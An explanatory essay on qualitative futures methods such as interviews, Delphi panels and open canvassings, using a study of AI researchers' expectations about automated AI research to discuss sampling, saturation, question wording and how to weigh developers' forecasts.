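# Asking developers, users and the public what they expect of advanced AI: qualitative futures methods and their limits

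## What these methods ask for, and why they use words instead of probabilities

Researchers use qualitative futures methods to get people to describe, in their own words, how they think some part of the world will change. In research on artificial intelligence (AI), these methods include interviews, workshops, written exercises and fieldwork. Participants may be developers, who research or build AI systems, users, who have experience of those systems, or members of the public who have never used one. The methods differ from forecasting surveys mainly in the questions asked. On the automation of AI research, for example, a forecaster asks for the year in which AI systems will do most of the work that human AI researchers do now, while an interviewer asks how that would happen, what would stop it and who would notice.

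For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and were semi-structured, with fixed topics and questions but free follow-ups. The 14 core questions included what the acceleration of AI research by AI will look like, which milestones would indicate it, whether companies would release such systems or keep them internal, and whether the participant's colleagues talk about any of this. The interviewer didn't ask for a date in any of the core questions, but often followed a prediction by asking what evidence would change the participant's mind.

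### The terms, in one example

An elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state what they expect or can imagine. The results mix different kinds of statements, and the interviews on automated AI research include every kind.

An expectation is what a person thinks is likely to happen. Hautala and Ahlqvist interviewed 26 people working with AI in Finland and Singapore for *Integrating futures imaginaries, expectations and anticipatory practices* (2022), and they define the term in nearly the same way. Participant 1 in the 2025 interviews, a frontier developer (someone at a company making the most capable systems), expected models to become very good at programming first, and soon afterwards better than people at machine-learning research.

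An imagined future is one that a person can describe, whether or not they think it likely. *Back to the Future*, Suckert's (2022) review of the sociological literature, uses the phrase more loosely to cover expectations, hopes, fears and forecasts, but the narrower sense is worth keeping. Twenty-three of the 25 participants were comfortable talking about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. So at least 14 people (23 + 16 − 25) were comfortable discussing the scenario and also voiced doubts about it. Treating willingness to discuss a future as belief in it would therefore badly misrepresent these interviews.

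A hope is a future that a person wants, and a fear is one that they dread. Neither includes an estimate of how likely that future is. Participant 12, a professor, feared that companies would stop needing researchers: "You become irrelevant." A doctoral student might hope that AI systems will run the dull experiments and leave the ideas to people, but think the opposite is more likely. In conversation, people switch between what they hope and what they expect without saying so, so careful interviewers ask about the two separately.

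A mechanism is the chain of causes by which a person thinks a change will come about. For example, Participant 1 thought that a model has to be able to judge its own answers, and that once it can, the time humans spend checking will stop limiting progress. A failure point is a step in such a chain where a person thinks something will break or do harm. Some participants thought that compute, the computing power that experiments need, could run short, which would stop the automation of AI research. Participant 25, at a nonprofit, thought this automation would become more dangerous when companies keep their best systems to themselves, because outsiders would then have less information.

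Many published visions of the future don't explain how it would come about. In *Let's Talk Futures*, a review of research on human-computer interaction, Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain that writers about distant futures often skip the steps that would lead there.

### What a number leaves out, and what words leave out

Suppose two developers both put the chance that AI systems will do most AI research by 2030 at 27 per cent. (The numbers here are invented.) Both think this depends on whether AI systems learn to pick good research ideas and whether there is enough compute to test them. The first developer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI systems will learn to pick good ideas and, if they do, a 30 per cent chance that there will be enough compute. The second reverses these estimates, so both forecasts come to 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent. Then a cheap new chip convinces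 both developers that the chance of enough compute is 90 per cent. The first developer's forecast rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, while the second's stays at 27 per cent. The original totals alone would not have shown that the developers disagreed about which condition was less likely to be met.

Good forecasters ask for the probability of each step, but they first need to know which steps to ask about. Interviews help identify them. Fifteen of the participants in the 2025 interviews separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and many called the missing ingredient creativity. Two said that producing ideas was easy and that the bottleneck was telling good ones from bad. A survey question about "creativity" would have hidden that disagreement.

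Participants answering in words can also say what their forecasts depend on. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Participant 1 came close to giving a date, reasoning that if this horizon keeps doubling about every four months, one can calculate when it will reach 40 hours. Others named observations that would change their views. Participant 12 wanted to see 10,000 lines of generated code, all correct. Participant 21, at a large technology company, wanted to see models get better at evaluating research ideas in areas on which they had no training. Twenty-two of the 25 transcripts contain such conditions or observations, which give even people who disagree with the speaker something to watch for.

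A person who answers in words can also reject the question. Participant 6, another frontier developer, objected to the idea that automation is absent today and that somebody will one day get it working, and saw it as much more gradual. Someone with this view can still give a forecaster a year, but the year will depend mostly on what the forecaster counts as automation.

This freedom makes the results vaguer. Field and colleagues told participants that they meant AI systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. They chose this wording over a stricter published definition, under which the systems could replace any remote research worker at a leading company, to avoid leading people towards one scenario. The choice is defensible, but two participants who both expected such systems soon may have been imagining very different ones.

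Qualitative methods cannot supply calibrated odds or measure prevalence, the share of a population that holds a view. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events they give a 70 per cent chance actually happen. Checking this requires many forecasts with numbers, deadlines and exact conditions, and "fairly likely in the next few years" has none of these. As for prevalence, 20 of the 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. If they had been drawn at random from all AI researchers, the true share would probably lie between 61 and 91 per cent, which is a wide range. They were not, so Field and colleagues disclaim any finding about consensus in the field. Even within the sample, the counts show only what people mentioned. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews, but the other 14 participants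 did not necessarily think it was plentiful.

### Delphi, future workshops and the sociology of expectations

The oldest of these methods, Delphi, came out of forecasting. According to the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, Olaf Helmer developed it in the late 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes Delphi as a way to get the most reliable consensus obtainable from a group of experts, using repeated questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967, the same Helmer) describes a version with four rounds. After a round, the organisers work out the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, and ask anyone outside it to defend or revise their answer. If the middle half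 of a panel expects automated AI research between 2029 and 2036, a member who answered 2060 is asked to defend that date or change it. Delphi was built to produce numbers, but it also collects reasons from the people with unusual views.

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that opinions converged over the rounds in most cases. This doesn't show that they became more accurate, because people may move after hearing a better argument or because they dislike disagreeing with the group. RAND itself published the harshest criticism of Delphi, *Delphi Assessment*, in which Sackman (1974) judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He recommended replacing it with rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps for informal brainstorming, but researchers continued to use it.

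Participants in the future workshops of the 1970s worked out what they wanted to happen, rather than estimating what would happen as Delphi panels do. The writer Robert Jungk, later with Norbert Müllert, wanted citizens whom planners seldom consulted to design their own futures, and had them criticise present conditions, invent alternatives and plan how to achieve them.

Around 2000 a group of sociologists began to study statements about the future as events in the present. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) presented the field under its current name in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, applied a related idea to whole nations. They compared nuclear power in the United States, where the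 state presented itself as a regulator containing a runaway technology, with South Korea, where the guiding idea was "atoms for development". The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Jasanoff and Kim called such shared visions sociotechnical imaginaries. Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, in *Shaping the future*, quote Jasanoff's later definition, by which an imaginary is a vision of a desirable future that people hold collectively and that institutions have made stable. A single developer's expectation is therefore not an imaginary, though it may well derive from one. Hautala and Ahlqvist treat the national AI strategies of Finland and Singapore as imaginaries, and their interviewees as people who turn those imaginaries into expectations and daily work.

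### Why a developer's forecast is partly a move

The main claim of the sociology of expectations is that stated expectations help to shape what happens by attracting money and staff and prompting rules. In one case Suckert collects, promises helped to coordinate venture capital and research funding in Australian biomedical technology. In another, favourable visions of a "bio-economy" guided the European Union regulations and research policies that then helped the sector to grow.

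Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s a leading British company predicted clinical trials in 1996. A prominent researcher recalled heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig's heart at fifty. The field attracted money, partly because drug companies saw a large market for medicines that suppress the immune system. A regulator said the official committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everybody was thinking of whole organs at the time. Then researchers ran into one immune barrier after another, and many people left the field.

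This case supports the claim but also shows its limits. Expectations filled seats on a committee but did not stop patients' bodies from rejecting the organs. Expectations Network's *About the network*, a statement by scholars in the field, calls expectations "fundamentally decisive" for the fortunes of technologies but soon concedes that early hype is often out of all proportion to the outcome. Both can be true if expectations decide who gets to try. A more serious problem is that investors may respond to the same laboratory results that inspired the promise, in which case the promise itself did little. Much of the testimony is also recollection, and Brown and Michael themselves warn that people tend to remember events in a way that fits how things turned out.

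Still, the claim applies to AI with some force, because the people who know most about frontier systems work for companies whose funding depends on expectations. Participant 23, a startup founder, said that the AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and that the key to this is managing what investors expect. More sceptical participants said outright that such companies have reason to exaggerate. Academics have their own incentives. Participant 18, a doctoral student, said that colleagues might take anyone who raised an intelligence explosion for a crackpot, and Participant 7, at a frontier company, thought that talking about it could cost an academic funding. Expressing doubt can also affect a technology's progress. Brown and Michael point out that a biotechnology researcher who predicts trouble for stem cells is helping to hold them back.

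The interviews were anonymous, so the 25 participants could not use them to raise money, and the pressure on them was indirect. It came from who had joined which institution (participants noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies) and from what each had grown used to saying there. Brown and Michael borrow the term "certainty trough" from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie: those closest to the research are unsure because they have watched experiments go wrong, while those who merely use the results are confident. But among the 25, the frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, and the academics more often saw major obstacles. One possible explanation is Brown and Michael's own amendment, that a scientist with something to sell speaks as an entrepreneur. Another is that the frontier developers had seen more. Participant 10 recalled objections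 that people had raised over the years inside the companies, and said that they had simply turned out false. The interviews alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both would lead to the same answers.

### Two readings of an answer

Any answer can be used as evidence about AI or about the person who gave it, and the two uses have different requirements.

An answer counts as evidence about AI only if the speaker is in a position to know, the answer contains a claim that others can check without trusting the speaker, and the speaker would have been less likely to give it if the facts were different. Some numbers, again invented, illustrate the last requirement. Suppose that a frontier developer would say "the path is clear" with probability 0.9 if it were clear and 0.8 if it were not, since everyone at work says so. A listener who began at even odds should move only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9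 + 0.8), or 53 per cent. Suppose also that an equally well-informed academic, who risks ridicule for saying the same thing, would say it with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.15 if it were false. The listener should then move from even odds to 80 per cent. An interest in the outcome makes a bare assertion less informative, though not necessarily wrong, so the listener should rely more on the reasons given for it.

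An answer can be evidence about the speaker even if it is false or poorly informed, but the thought must be the speaker's own. Interviewers can influence an answer without noticing. Field and colleagues described the scenario *AI 2027*, in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year, to participants who had not read it. A participant who then talks of runaway acceleration may be repeating the description. The researcher also needs to know the speaker's position and how people in other positions answer the same question. Before generalising to a group, the researcher needs a sample that represents it.

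Participant 1's remark about time horizons can be read as a claim about AI and as evidence about the speaker. The participant said that the horizon doubles every four months, which METR's measurements can confirm or refute regardless of who says it. The participant added that they simply assume something like this is true for planning purposes. That assumption is a fact about a frontier developer, and would remain one even if the trend broke the following month.

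## Choosing whom to ask, and how many

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to an interview, and 25 agreed, including Participant 1. For some purposes the other 157 hardly matter, since anyone can check a proposed mechanism regardless of who describes it. But a claim about what developers in general expect, or what the public fears, is only as reliable as the way the researcher recruited the participants.

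### Developers, users and everyone else

Frontier developers are the obvious people to ask how AI research would come to be automated, because they work with systthat nobody outside their companies has used and they hear their companies' plans. They may also have the most to lose by answering. Seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier companies, and four more used to work at one. Former employees know how the work is done and no longer depend on the company for a salary, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and people who leave may have a different outlook from people who stay.

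The remaining 14 were nine academics, two researchers at large technology companies, a startup founder and two people at nonprofits. They know less about frontier systems, so they have less to withhold, but they can still judge a technical argument. Several doubted things that the frontier developers took for granted.

Users know how a system behaves in their own work. An accountant who has spent a year correcting an AI system's ledgers may describe a failure that its developers have never seen. Non-users lack this experience, but AI may still change their jobs, and their expectations differ from users'. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 54 per cent of those who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, against 70 per cent of those who don't use AI at all. Education probably doesn't explain the gap, since the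 heaviest users are more often college-educated and Americans with more education worried more. Experience may reassure people, or people who expect to do well out of AI may take it up first. Either way, a study that recruits only users will understate how worried the public is.

### Random, purposive and snowball samples

In a random sample, every member of the population has a known probability of being invited, so the researcher can calculate how much the sample is likely to differ from the population, provided that the people selected take part. Random sampling needs a list to draw from. Conference programmes can serve as a list of AI researchers, and the researcher Vael Gates used random sampling to recruit some for interviews, but no outsider has a staff list for the frontier companies.

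In a purposive sample, the researcher picks people for what they are likely to know. Field and colleagues searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", then wrote to authors who had built tools for AI-assisted research or had argued for or against explosive growth. Seven participants came from this search. Eight more came from workshops on subjects such as AI agents for science at NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences. This is a sensible way to find people with views on the subject, but it will tend to miss researchers who don't take it seriously enough to write about it.

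A snowball sample grows as participants name other people to ask. The last ten participants in Field and colleagues' study came through such recommendations or through contacts from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. A recommendation reaches people who would ignore a stranger's email, but participants mostly recommend people they know, who often share their views. Field and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking for names of people who might disagree. This brings in more arguments but makes the sample less representative of the field, because a search for dissenters finds more of them than random sampling would.

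These choices could have pushed the results in opposite directions. Contacts from a safety programme are probably more worried than the average AI researcher, and invited dissenters are probably less worried than the people who recommended them. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

### Who doesn't talk

In *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, van Rijnsoever (2017) says that a researcher learns something from a source only if the source has the information and is willing and able to share it, and the researcher notices it. With frontier developers, the main doubt is whether the source is willing and able to share. A confidentiality agreement can forbid an employee to discuss unreleased models, training methods or internal plans, the topics an interviewer would most like to hear about. Even without such an agreement, an employee who believes in the company or owns part of it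 may keep from an outsider doubts that they share freely with colleagues.

Some people will decline an invitation to take part, and others will accept but leave things out. Refusals are harder to study because they leave no transcript. Field and colleagues don't report how many of the 182 people worked at frontier companies or how many they approached by each route, so readers can't tell whether frontier developers refused more often than academics.

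To make talking safer, the interviewers let participants skip questions, withdraw within 48 hours and review their quotations before publication. They also removed names from the transcripts, described employers only by type, and told participants that they spoke for themselves and not for an organisation. These measures reduce the risk of embarrassment or trouble with a manager, but they don't release anyone from a contract. They also make the testimony harder to assess. Readers can't tell from "Research Scientist, Frontier AI Company" whether Participant 3 works on automating research or on something remote from it, and the value of the testimony depends on that.

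### What 25 answers say about 182 people

Twenty of the 25 participants (80 per cent) put automated AI research among the gravest AI risks. For a random sample, the 95 per cent interval would be 61 to 91 per cent. It contains every true share p for which the observed 80 per cent lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/25). At p = 0.61, the standard error is 0.098 and 0.61 + 1.96 × 0.098 is about 0.80, so 61 per cent is the lower end. The same check at 91 per cent gives the upper end.

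The formula accounts only for random sampling error. Only 14 per cent of the people invited took part, and the formula treats the decision to take part as unrelated to opinion. If we assume nothing about the views of the 157 who did not take part, the share of all 182 who held the view could be anywhere from 11 per cent (20 ÷ 182), if none of the 157 held it, to 97 per cent (177 ÷ 182), if all of them did. The gap between these bounds is 86 percentage points, which equals the proportion who did not take part.

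Neither extreme is likely, but a fairly ordinary difference in willingness to talk is enough to mislead. In an invented example, 91 of the 182 people think the risk is severe and 91 don't. If one in five of the first group and one in 13 of the second agreed to an interview, the researchers would interview 18 people who held the view and 7 who didn't. They would report that 72 per cent held an opinion that only half the group held, and no one could detect the error from the transcripts.

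The search terms, workshops and contacts had already selected the 182 from AI researchers in general, so the bounds of 11 and 97 per cent hold with certainty only for the people on the invitation list.

### The chance of hearing a view at all

Interviewers often care more about whether they will hear a view at all than about how common it is. If a proportion p of a population would voice a view in an interview, the probability that one randomly chosen person doesn't voice it is 1 − p, and the probability that none of n independently chosen people voices it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of hearing the view at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

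Field and colleagues mention two earlier interview studies on the automation of AI research, one with 5 researchers and one with 8. The table gives the chances for samples of those sizes and for their own sample of 25.

| Share who would voice the view | 5 interviews | 8 interviews | 25 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 94% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 57% | 93% |
| 5% | 23% | 34% | 72% |
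| 2% | 10% | 15% | 40% |

A researcher who interviews 25 people will probably hear a view that one person in ten would voice, but one who interviews only 5 will more likely miss it. Views within a subgroup are easier to miss because the subgroup is smaller. Interviewing seven frontier developers, for example, gives only a 52 per cent chance of hearing something that a tenth of frontier developers would say. If none of 25 randomly chosen people raises an idea, the share who would raise it is probably below about 11 per cent, which could still be many people.

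The formula assumes that participants are selected randomly and independently, which was not true of the interviews on automated AI research. Friends and colleagues tend to agree, so each adds less than a stranger would. In the extreme case, if 25 participants came from five circles whose members all thought alike, the 25 interviews would give only as much information as five, and the chance of hearing a view held in a tenth of such circles would drop from 93 to 41 per cent. Reticence also lowers the chance of hearing a view. If a tenth of developers hold a view but half of those keep quiet about it, the 5 per cent row of the table applies, and the chance of hearing it in 25 interviews is 72 per cent.

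Deliberate selection can also require far fewer sources than random selection. Van Rijnsoever simulated 1,100 populations, each with 5,000 sources that together held up to 101 pieces of information, and counted how many sources a researcher must consult to find every piece. When there were 101 pieces and the average source held fewer than a tenth of them, random selection generally took more than 1,000 sources. A researcher who consulted only sources that held at least one new piece needed about 46, and one who always knew which source would add the most needed about 20.

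The figure of 46 is too low because the simulation didn't count the sources it discarded for adding nothing new. Van Rijnsoever defends this on the grounds that researchers often make enquiries before an interview, and that a snowball recommendation can serve the same purpose. In practice, some interviews will still repeat what earlier ones found. These repeats help researchers check what a developer says, which may be false by mistake or on purpose. A more efficient selection leaves fewer other people in the sample who could confirm it.

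### Saturation

Most interviewers stop at saturation, the point where further interviews produce little or nothing new, rather than choosing a sample size from a formula. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) traces the idea to the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, who in 1967 used the term for the point where further data stop adding to a theory. Later researchers applied it to any list of themes.

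The best-known figures on how many interviews are enough come from 60 interviews with female sex workers in West Africa. Guest and colleagues found 114 themes in them, 70 per cent of which appeared within the first six interviews and 92 per cent within the first 12. Many researchers have since treated about a dozen interviews as enough, but a study that spans several cultures can need more. In another study that Guest and colleagues describe, fewer than 16 interviews sufficed at each of four sites, but finding the themes that ran across the cultures took 20 to 40. A study comparing frontier developers with academics has a similar problem.

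Guest and colleagues also point out that these percentages can mislead. They divide the themes found so far by the themes found in the whole study, so every study reaches 100 per cent at its last interview, whether it stops at 12 or at 60. They propose instead dividing the number of new themes in the latest interviews by the number found in an early batch. Suppose the first four interviews yield 40 themes, the fifth adds three, and the sixth and seventh add one each. Interviews five and six together add 4 ÷ 40, or 10 per cent, so the researcher carries on. Interviews six and seven add 5 per cent, which meets the looser of the two thresholds that Guest and colleagues propose. The stricter one requires a run with no new themes. They concede that the choice of threshold is subjective, and that meeting it does not guarantee that the next interview will yield nothing new.

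Others reject the whole exercise. Clarke and Braun (2019), in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, argue that researchers create meaning by interpreting data rather than finding it there, so a decision to stop is always "situated and subjective". They are writing about analysis in which the researcher's own reading shapes the themes. The interviews on automated AI research support them on one point, which is that saturation depends on how finely the coder sorts the remarks. A coder who labelled every remark about missing creativity "creativity" would soon have stopped finding anything new. A coder who separated having ideas from telling good ideas from bad would have kept finding new things for longer in the same transcripts.

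The word "saturation" has no settled meaning, and Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, distinguish four approaches to it. One alternative is "information power". As *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* summarises it, a study needs fewer participants if it has a narrow aim, a specific group of people, an established theory and good conversations. This advice gives no number, but it covers the right considerations. Twenty-five participants may be plenty if they are specialists discussing one mechanism, but are probably too few if they are members of the public discussing "the future of AI".

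Counting new themes is modestly useful if the researcher states which people and codes the count covers. However, it misses views held only by people the researcher did not recruit. An interviewer who speaks only to believers in an intelligence explosion will reach saturation quickly without hearing the case against it.

### An open canvassing and two surveys

Some researchers give up long conversations to reach more people. In autumn 2023 the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina wrote to 2,000 experts and asked how AI would have changed life by 2040. Rainie and Anderson (2024), in *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*, report that 328 answered at least one question and 166 wrote an answer to the main one. Invitees could pass the link on, so nobody knows the exact response rate. Of those who gave a main area of interest, 33 per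 cent were professors or teachers and 9 per cent were technology developers or administrators. Many signed their essays with their name and employer, which lets readers see who is speaking but makes each essay a public statement.

Rainie and Anderson call the canvassing nonscientific. They paired it with a survey of 1,021 American adults by the polling company Ipsos, which recruits its panel through randomly selected telephone numbers and addresses and lends a computer to members without internet access. Several questions in the canvassing and the survey matched. On people's day-to-day work tasks, 72 per cent of the experts expected AI to do more good than harm by 2040, compared with 31 per cent of the public. On privacy, 79 per cent of the experts and 66 per cent of the public expected more harm than good.

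Part of that difference comes from the answer options. The public could answer "not sure", and nearly a fifth did, while the experts' results show no such option. Excluding people who were unsure or refused to answer raises the public's figure on privacy to about 80 per cent, which closes the gap. The public's figure on work tasks rises only to 38 per cent, so the two groups did disagree there. The essays alone could not have shown that the experts were unusually optimistic about work.

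Elon has since repeated the canvassing with a new question about human resilience. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 experts and heard from 386, of whom 251 wrote something. Of the respondents, 82 per cent expect AI to play a significantly larger role within ten years, but fewer than one in ten of those invited responded, so this figure can hardly be generalised beyond them. The essays are a good source of imagined futures, from "analog communities" of people who give up smart devices to institutions that hold unemployment down by lowering the retirement age. However, of the 197 essayists who answered a question about language models, 26 per cent said they had used one in writing their response, so some of the wording, and perhaps some of the thinking, may not be theirs.

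Anthropic's survey was designed to measure how common opinions are. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. It set quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity in each state, and Anthropic reports results weighted to match the population. The margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, which accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled. The survey reached only people who are online, and weighting cannot supply the answers of people who are offline, presumably among the least likely to have used AI.

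A survey like this can test an interview finding. Anthropic had earlier interviewed 81,000 Claude users who had chosen to take part, and their main fears included job loss and cognitive dependency (losing the ability to think for oneself). In the survey, 64 per cent of Americans worried about job loss and 56 per cent about dependency, the two highest figures among 20 possible harms, which suggests that these fears are not peculiar to people who use Claude and like talking about it. The ranking is a better test of the interviews than the percentages, because respondents saw a list, which prompts worries they might not have raised unaided, and Anthropic counted as worried anyone who chose a level above the lowest of five.

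The survey also supported an interview finding about educators. In the interviews, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average participant to say they had seen people's thinking skills decline. In the survey, they were the occupation second most worried about dependency, after people in arts and design. The survey result doesn't replicate the interview finding, because it concerns what educators worry about rather than what they have seen.

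Neither result shows that AI will make people dependent. Anthropic asked respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Most of the worried respondents therefore feared dependency in the future or saw it in others. The survey measured how widespread that fear was among Americans in late 2025.

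Surveys can cover AI researchers as well as the public. To find out how many AI researchers share the view of those 20 participants, someone could turn it into a closed question and send it to a random sample. If the true share is near 80 per cent, a margin of five points needs about 246 answers. At the acceptance rate that Field and colleagues had, getting them would take roughly 1,800 invitations, and the worst-case bounds would still be 86 points apart. Only a higher response rate would narrow that gap, and a two-minute question should get more replies than an hour's interview.

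## Interviewing developers about how change will come

Researchers need to know what a developer's view is before they can turn it into a two-minute survey question. To find out, interviewers ask developers to describe, one step at a time, how they expect change to happen. Six questions cover most of this: what will change, by what steps, what limits the change, what goes wrong, who would see it, and what evidence would change the developer's mind.

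### Six questions and their wording

| Question | Weak wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| What will change? | How will AI transform your research? | Take me through your last working day. Which of those tasks, if any, do you expect an AI system to do in five years? |
| By what steps? | Do you expect an intelligence explosion? | What would have to happen before that was possible? What would follow from it? |
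| What limits it? | Will compute be a bottleneck? | What could slow this down or stop it? If that problem went away, what would the next one be? |
| What goes wrong? | How worried are you about the risks? | At which of the steps you described could something break or do harm, and to whom? |
| Who would see it? | Will the companies be open about it? | If a company reached this step next month, who would know within a week? How would anyone else find out? |
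| What would change your mind? | How confident are you? | What could happen in the next year that would make you drop this prediction? |

The question about what will change sets the topic for the rest of the interview, so it should start from something the developer knows at first hand, such as a working day. Describing that day gives the interviewer a list of real tasks to come back to. Asking how AI will transform the research is weaker because it assumes that AI will do so, and "transform" could mean anything from a better search tool to the replacement of every researcher.

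Asking developers to name the steps before an intelligence explosion makes them think about how it would happen. If asked only whether they expect one, they can answer based on what they have heard about the phrase. Asking about limits shows where they think the chain of steps could stop. If the interviewer suggests compute as a limit, few developers will deny that it matters, and nobody will know whether they would have thought of it themselves. Following up by asking what the next problem would be is useful because removing one limit often exposes another.

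Developers asked about the steps in a change name a point where it could fail, rather than just describing how they feel, as they do when asked about their worries. Asking who would see the change shows whether outsiders could check the prediction and who could react. In response to the weak wording, developers mostly give opinions about the companies' honesty.

Asking developers what would change their minds does more than any other question to separate evidence about AI from evidence about the speaker, because a developer who can't answer has mostly described an attitude. A confidence rating can't replace this question, since people can be 90 per cent sure of something without knowing what would count against it.

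The order of the questions matters because each one draws on the answer before it. Interviewers should also hold back their own terms, scenarios and suggestions until the participant has answered freely.

### From a working day to automated research

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, began eight one-hour interviews with AI researchers and engineers by asking them to describe a typical day. They said that choosing what to investigate is vital but quick, while writing and debugging code takes up much of their time. An AI system could therefore do the work that fills half of a researcher's hours and still leave the most important decisions to the researcher.

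When Owen asked about the next five years, two participants expected AI agents to write the code and run the experiments from plain-language descriptions. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. All eight thought automation would centre on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or interpreting results.

Owen then described some test tasks. In one, an AI agent has to replace part of a language model with a variant that needs less compute, retrain the model and measure its performance. Five participants thought that an agent that could run well-defined experiments like this would speed up AI research considerably, and one of them estimated it would save 60 per cent of their time. Another participant thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

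The two participants who expected least from the next five years also doubted that passing the tests would make much difference. Owen points out that they may expect much the same capabilities as the others and disagree only about how useful those would be. A survey that asked for a date would have recorded this difference as a disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

Field and colleagues started with a question further from daily work, asking participants how they expected AI to accelerate AI research in the coming years. This wording presupposes the acceleration. They also defined terms for participants at first mention. A "frontier AI company" meant xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and a "red line" meant a limit that, once crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

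The published list of terms defines an intelligence explosion as "exponential growth" in AI capabilities, but the interview script defines it as explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". Someone could easily accept one and reject the other, since even a quantity that doubles every ten years grows exponentially. It is unclear which version participants heard, which makes their agreement or doubt harder to interpret.

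Seventeen of the 25 participants described a similar path to automated research, which Field and colleagues divide into three stages. In the research speed-up stage, people do the research with faster tools and still have to check the results. In the collaboration stage, AI systems handle parts of a project while people set its direction. In the full-loop stage, AI systems carry out complete research cycles on their own. Participant 12, the professor who feared becoming irrelevant, expected companies to try to remove people from the process at this last stage, because people would be slowing it down.

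The stages are a reasonable summary, but the boundary between speed-up and collaboration partly reflects the analysts' own judgment. Field and colleagues illustrate both stages with remarks by Participant 7, who imagined a coding assistant that made them five times faster in one and three to five times faster in the other. Participants agreed much more about the early steps than about what happens once AI systems can do research alone.

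### Limits, and the difference between ideas and execution

Participants mentioned possible limits on automated research in 16 of the 25 transcripts. Of the 11 who mentioned compute, some saw an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Five participants mentioned data. Participant 3 thought data was perhaps the only limit, and that it set a ceiling on how far a system can improve itself.

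The most interesting disagreement was about research ideas. Participant 17, a doctoral student, argued that most ideas are mediocre but a few are enormously valuable, and that machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data instead of what is exceptional. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas will matter. Participant 13, a professor, described research as a huge search through the choices that affect a model's performance and saw no obstacle to automating what a doctoral student does.

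These two mechanisms lead to different predictions about compute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one idea in 100 is good and a laboratory has enough compute to test 200. It will find about two good ideas, whether an AI system has supplied 200 candidates or 20,000. If the system can also reject 90% of the bad ideas and none of the good ones, about one in 11 of the remaining ideas is good, and the same 200 tests will find about 18. So an interviewer who hears "compute is the limit" should ask how well the participant expects AI systems to judge ideas, because better judgement would let laboratories find more good ideas with the same compute.

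Owen's participants named some less obvious obstacles. If an unreliable agent reports that a new method doesn't work, the researcher can't tell whether the method failed or the agent made a coding mistake. Two participants also thought that researchers need to know the details of an implementation to understand their results, and one of them said that writing it oneself is part of doing good research. On this view, researchers who delegate the coding save hours but lose some of the understanding that leads to the next idea.

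### What goes wrong, and who would see it

Field and colleagues found that interviewees in 18 of the 25 transcripts worried that automated research would make other AI risks worse. Participant 2 called it "a superset worry". In 17 transcripts, interviewees feared that AI would advance faster than people and institutions could adapt. Concentration of power came up in six, and Participant 8 expected whoever got there first to keep control permanently. Six also mentioned people losing their jobs or their relevance.

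Many of the 18 may have agreed with an idea they would not have raised themselves, because the interviewers asked whether they saw automated research "significantly amplifying other risks". None of the core questions mentions concentration of power, so the six mentions of it may better reflect what participants were already thinking about. The abstract lists concentration of power among the concerns participants raised most often, which doesn't match the counts in the results.

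The interviewers asked whether organisations would release AI systems that greatly speed up AI research or keep them internal. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six said it depended on things like company culture or government action. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected such capabilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use", which is a weaker claim than expecting companies to keep the models entirely to themselves.

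The most common reason for secrecy, given in 12 transcripts, was that selling such a system would help the company's competitors. Ten transcripts included the argument that compute is worth more inside the company. Participant 10 guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work that a company would otherwise pay researchers $1 million to do. Security came up in six transcripts, including the danger that rivals would copy a released model.

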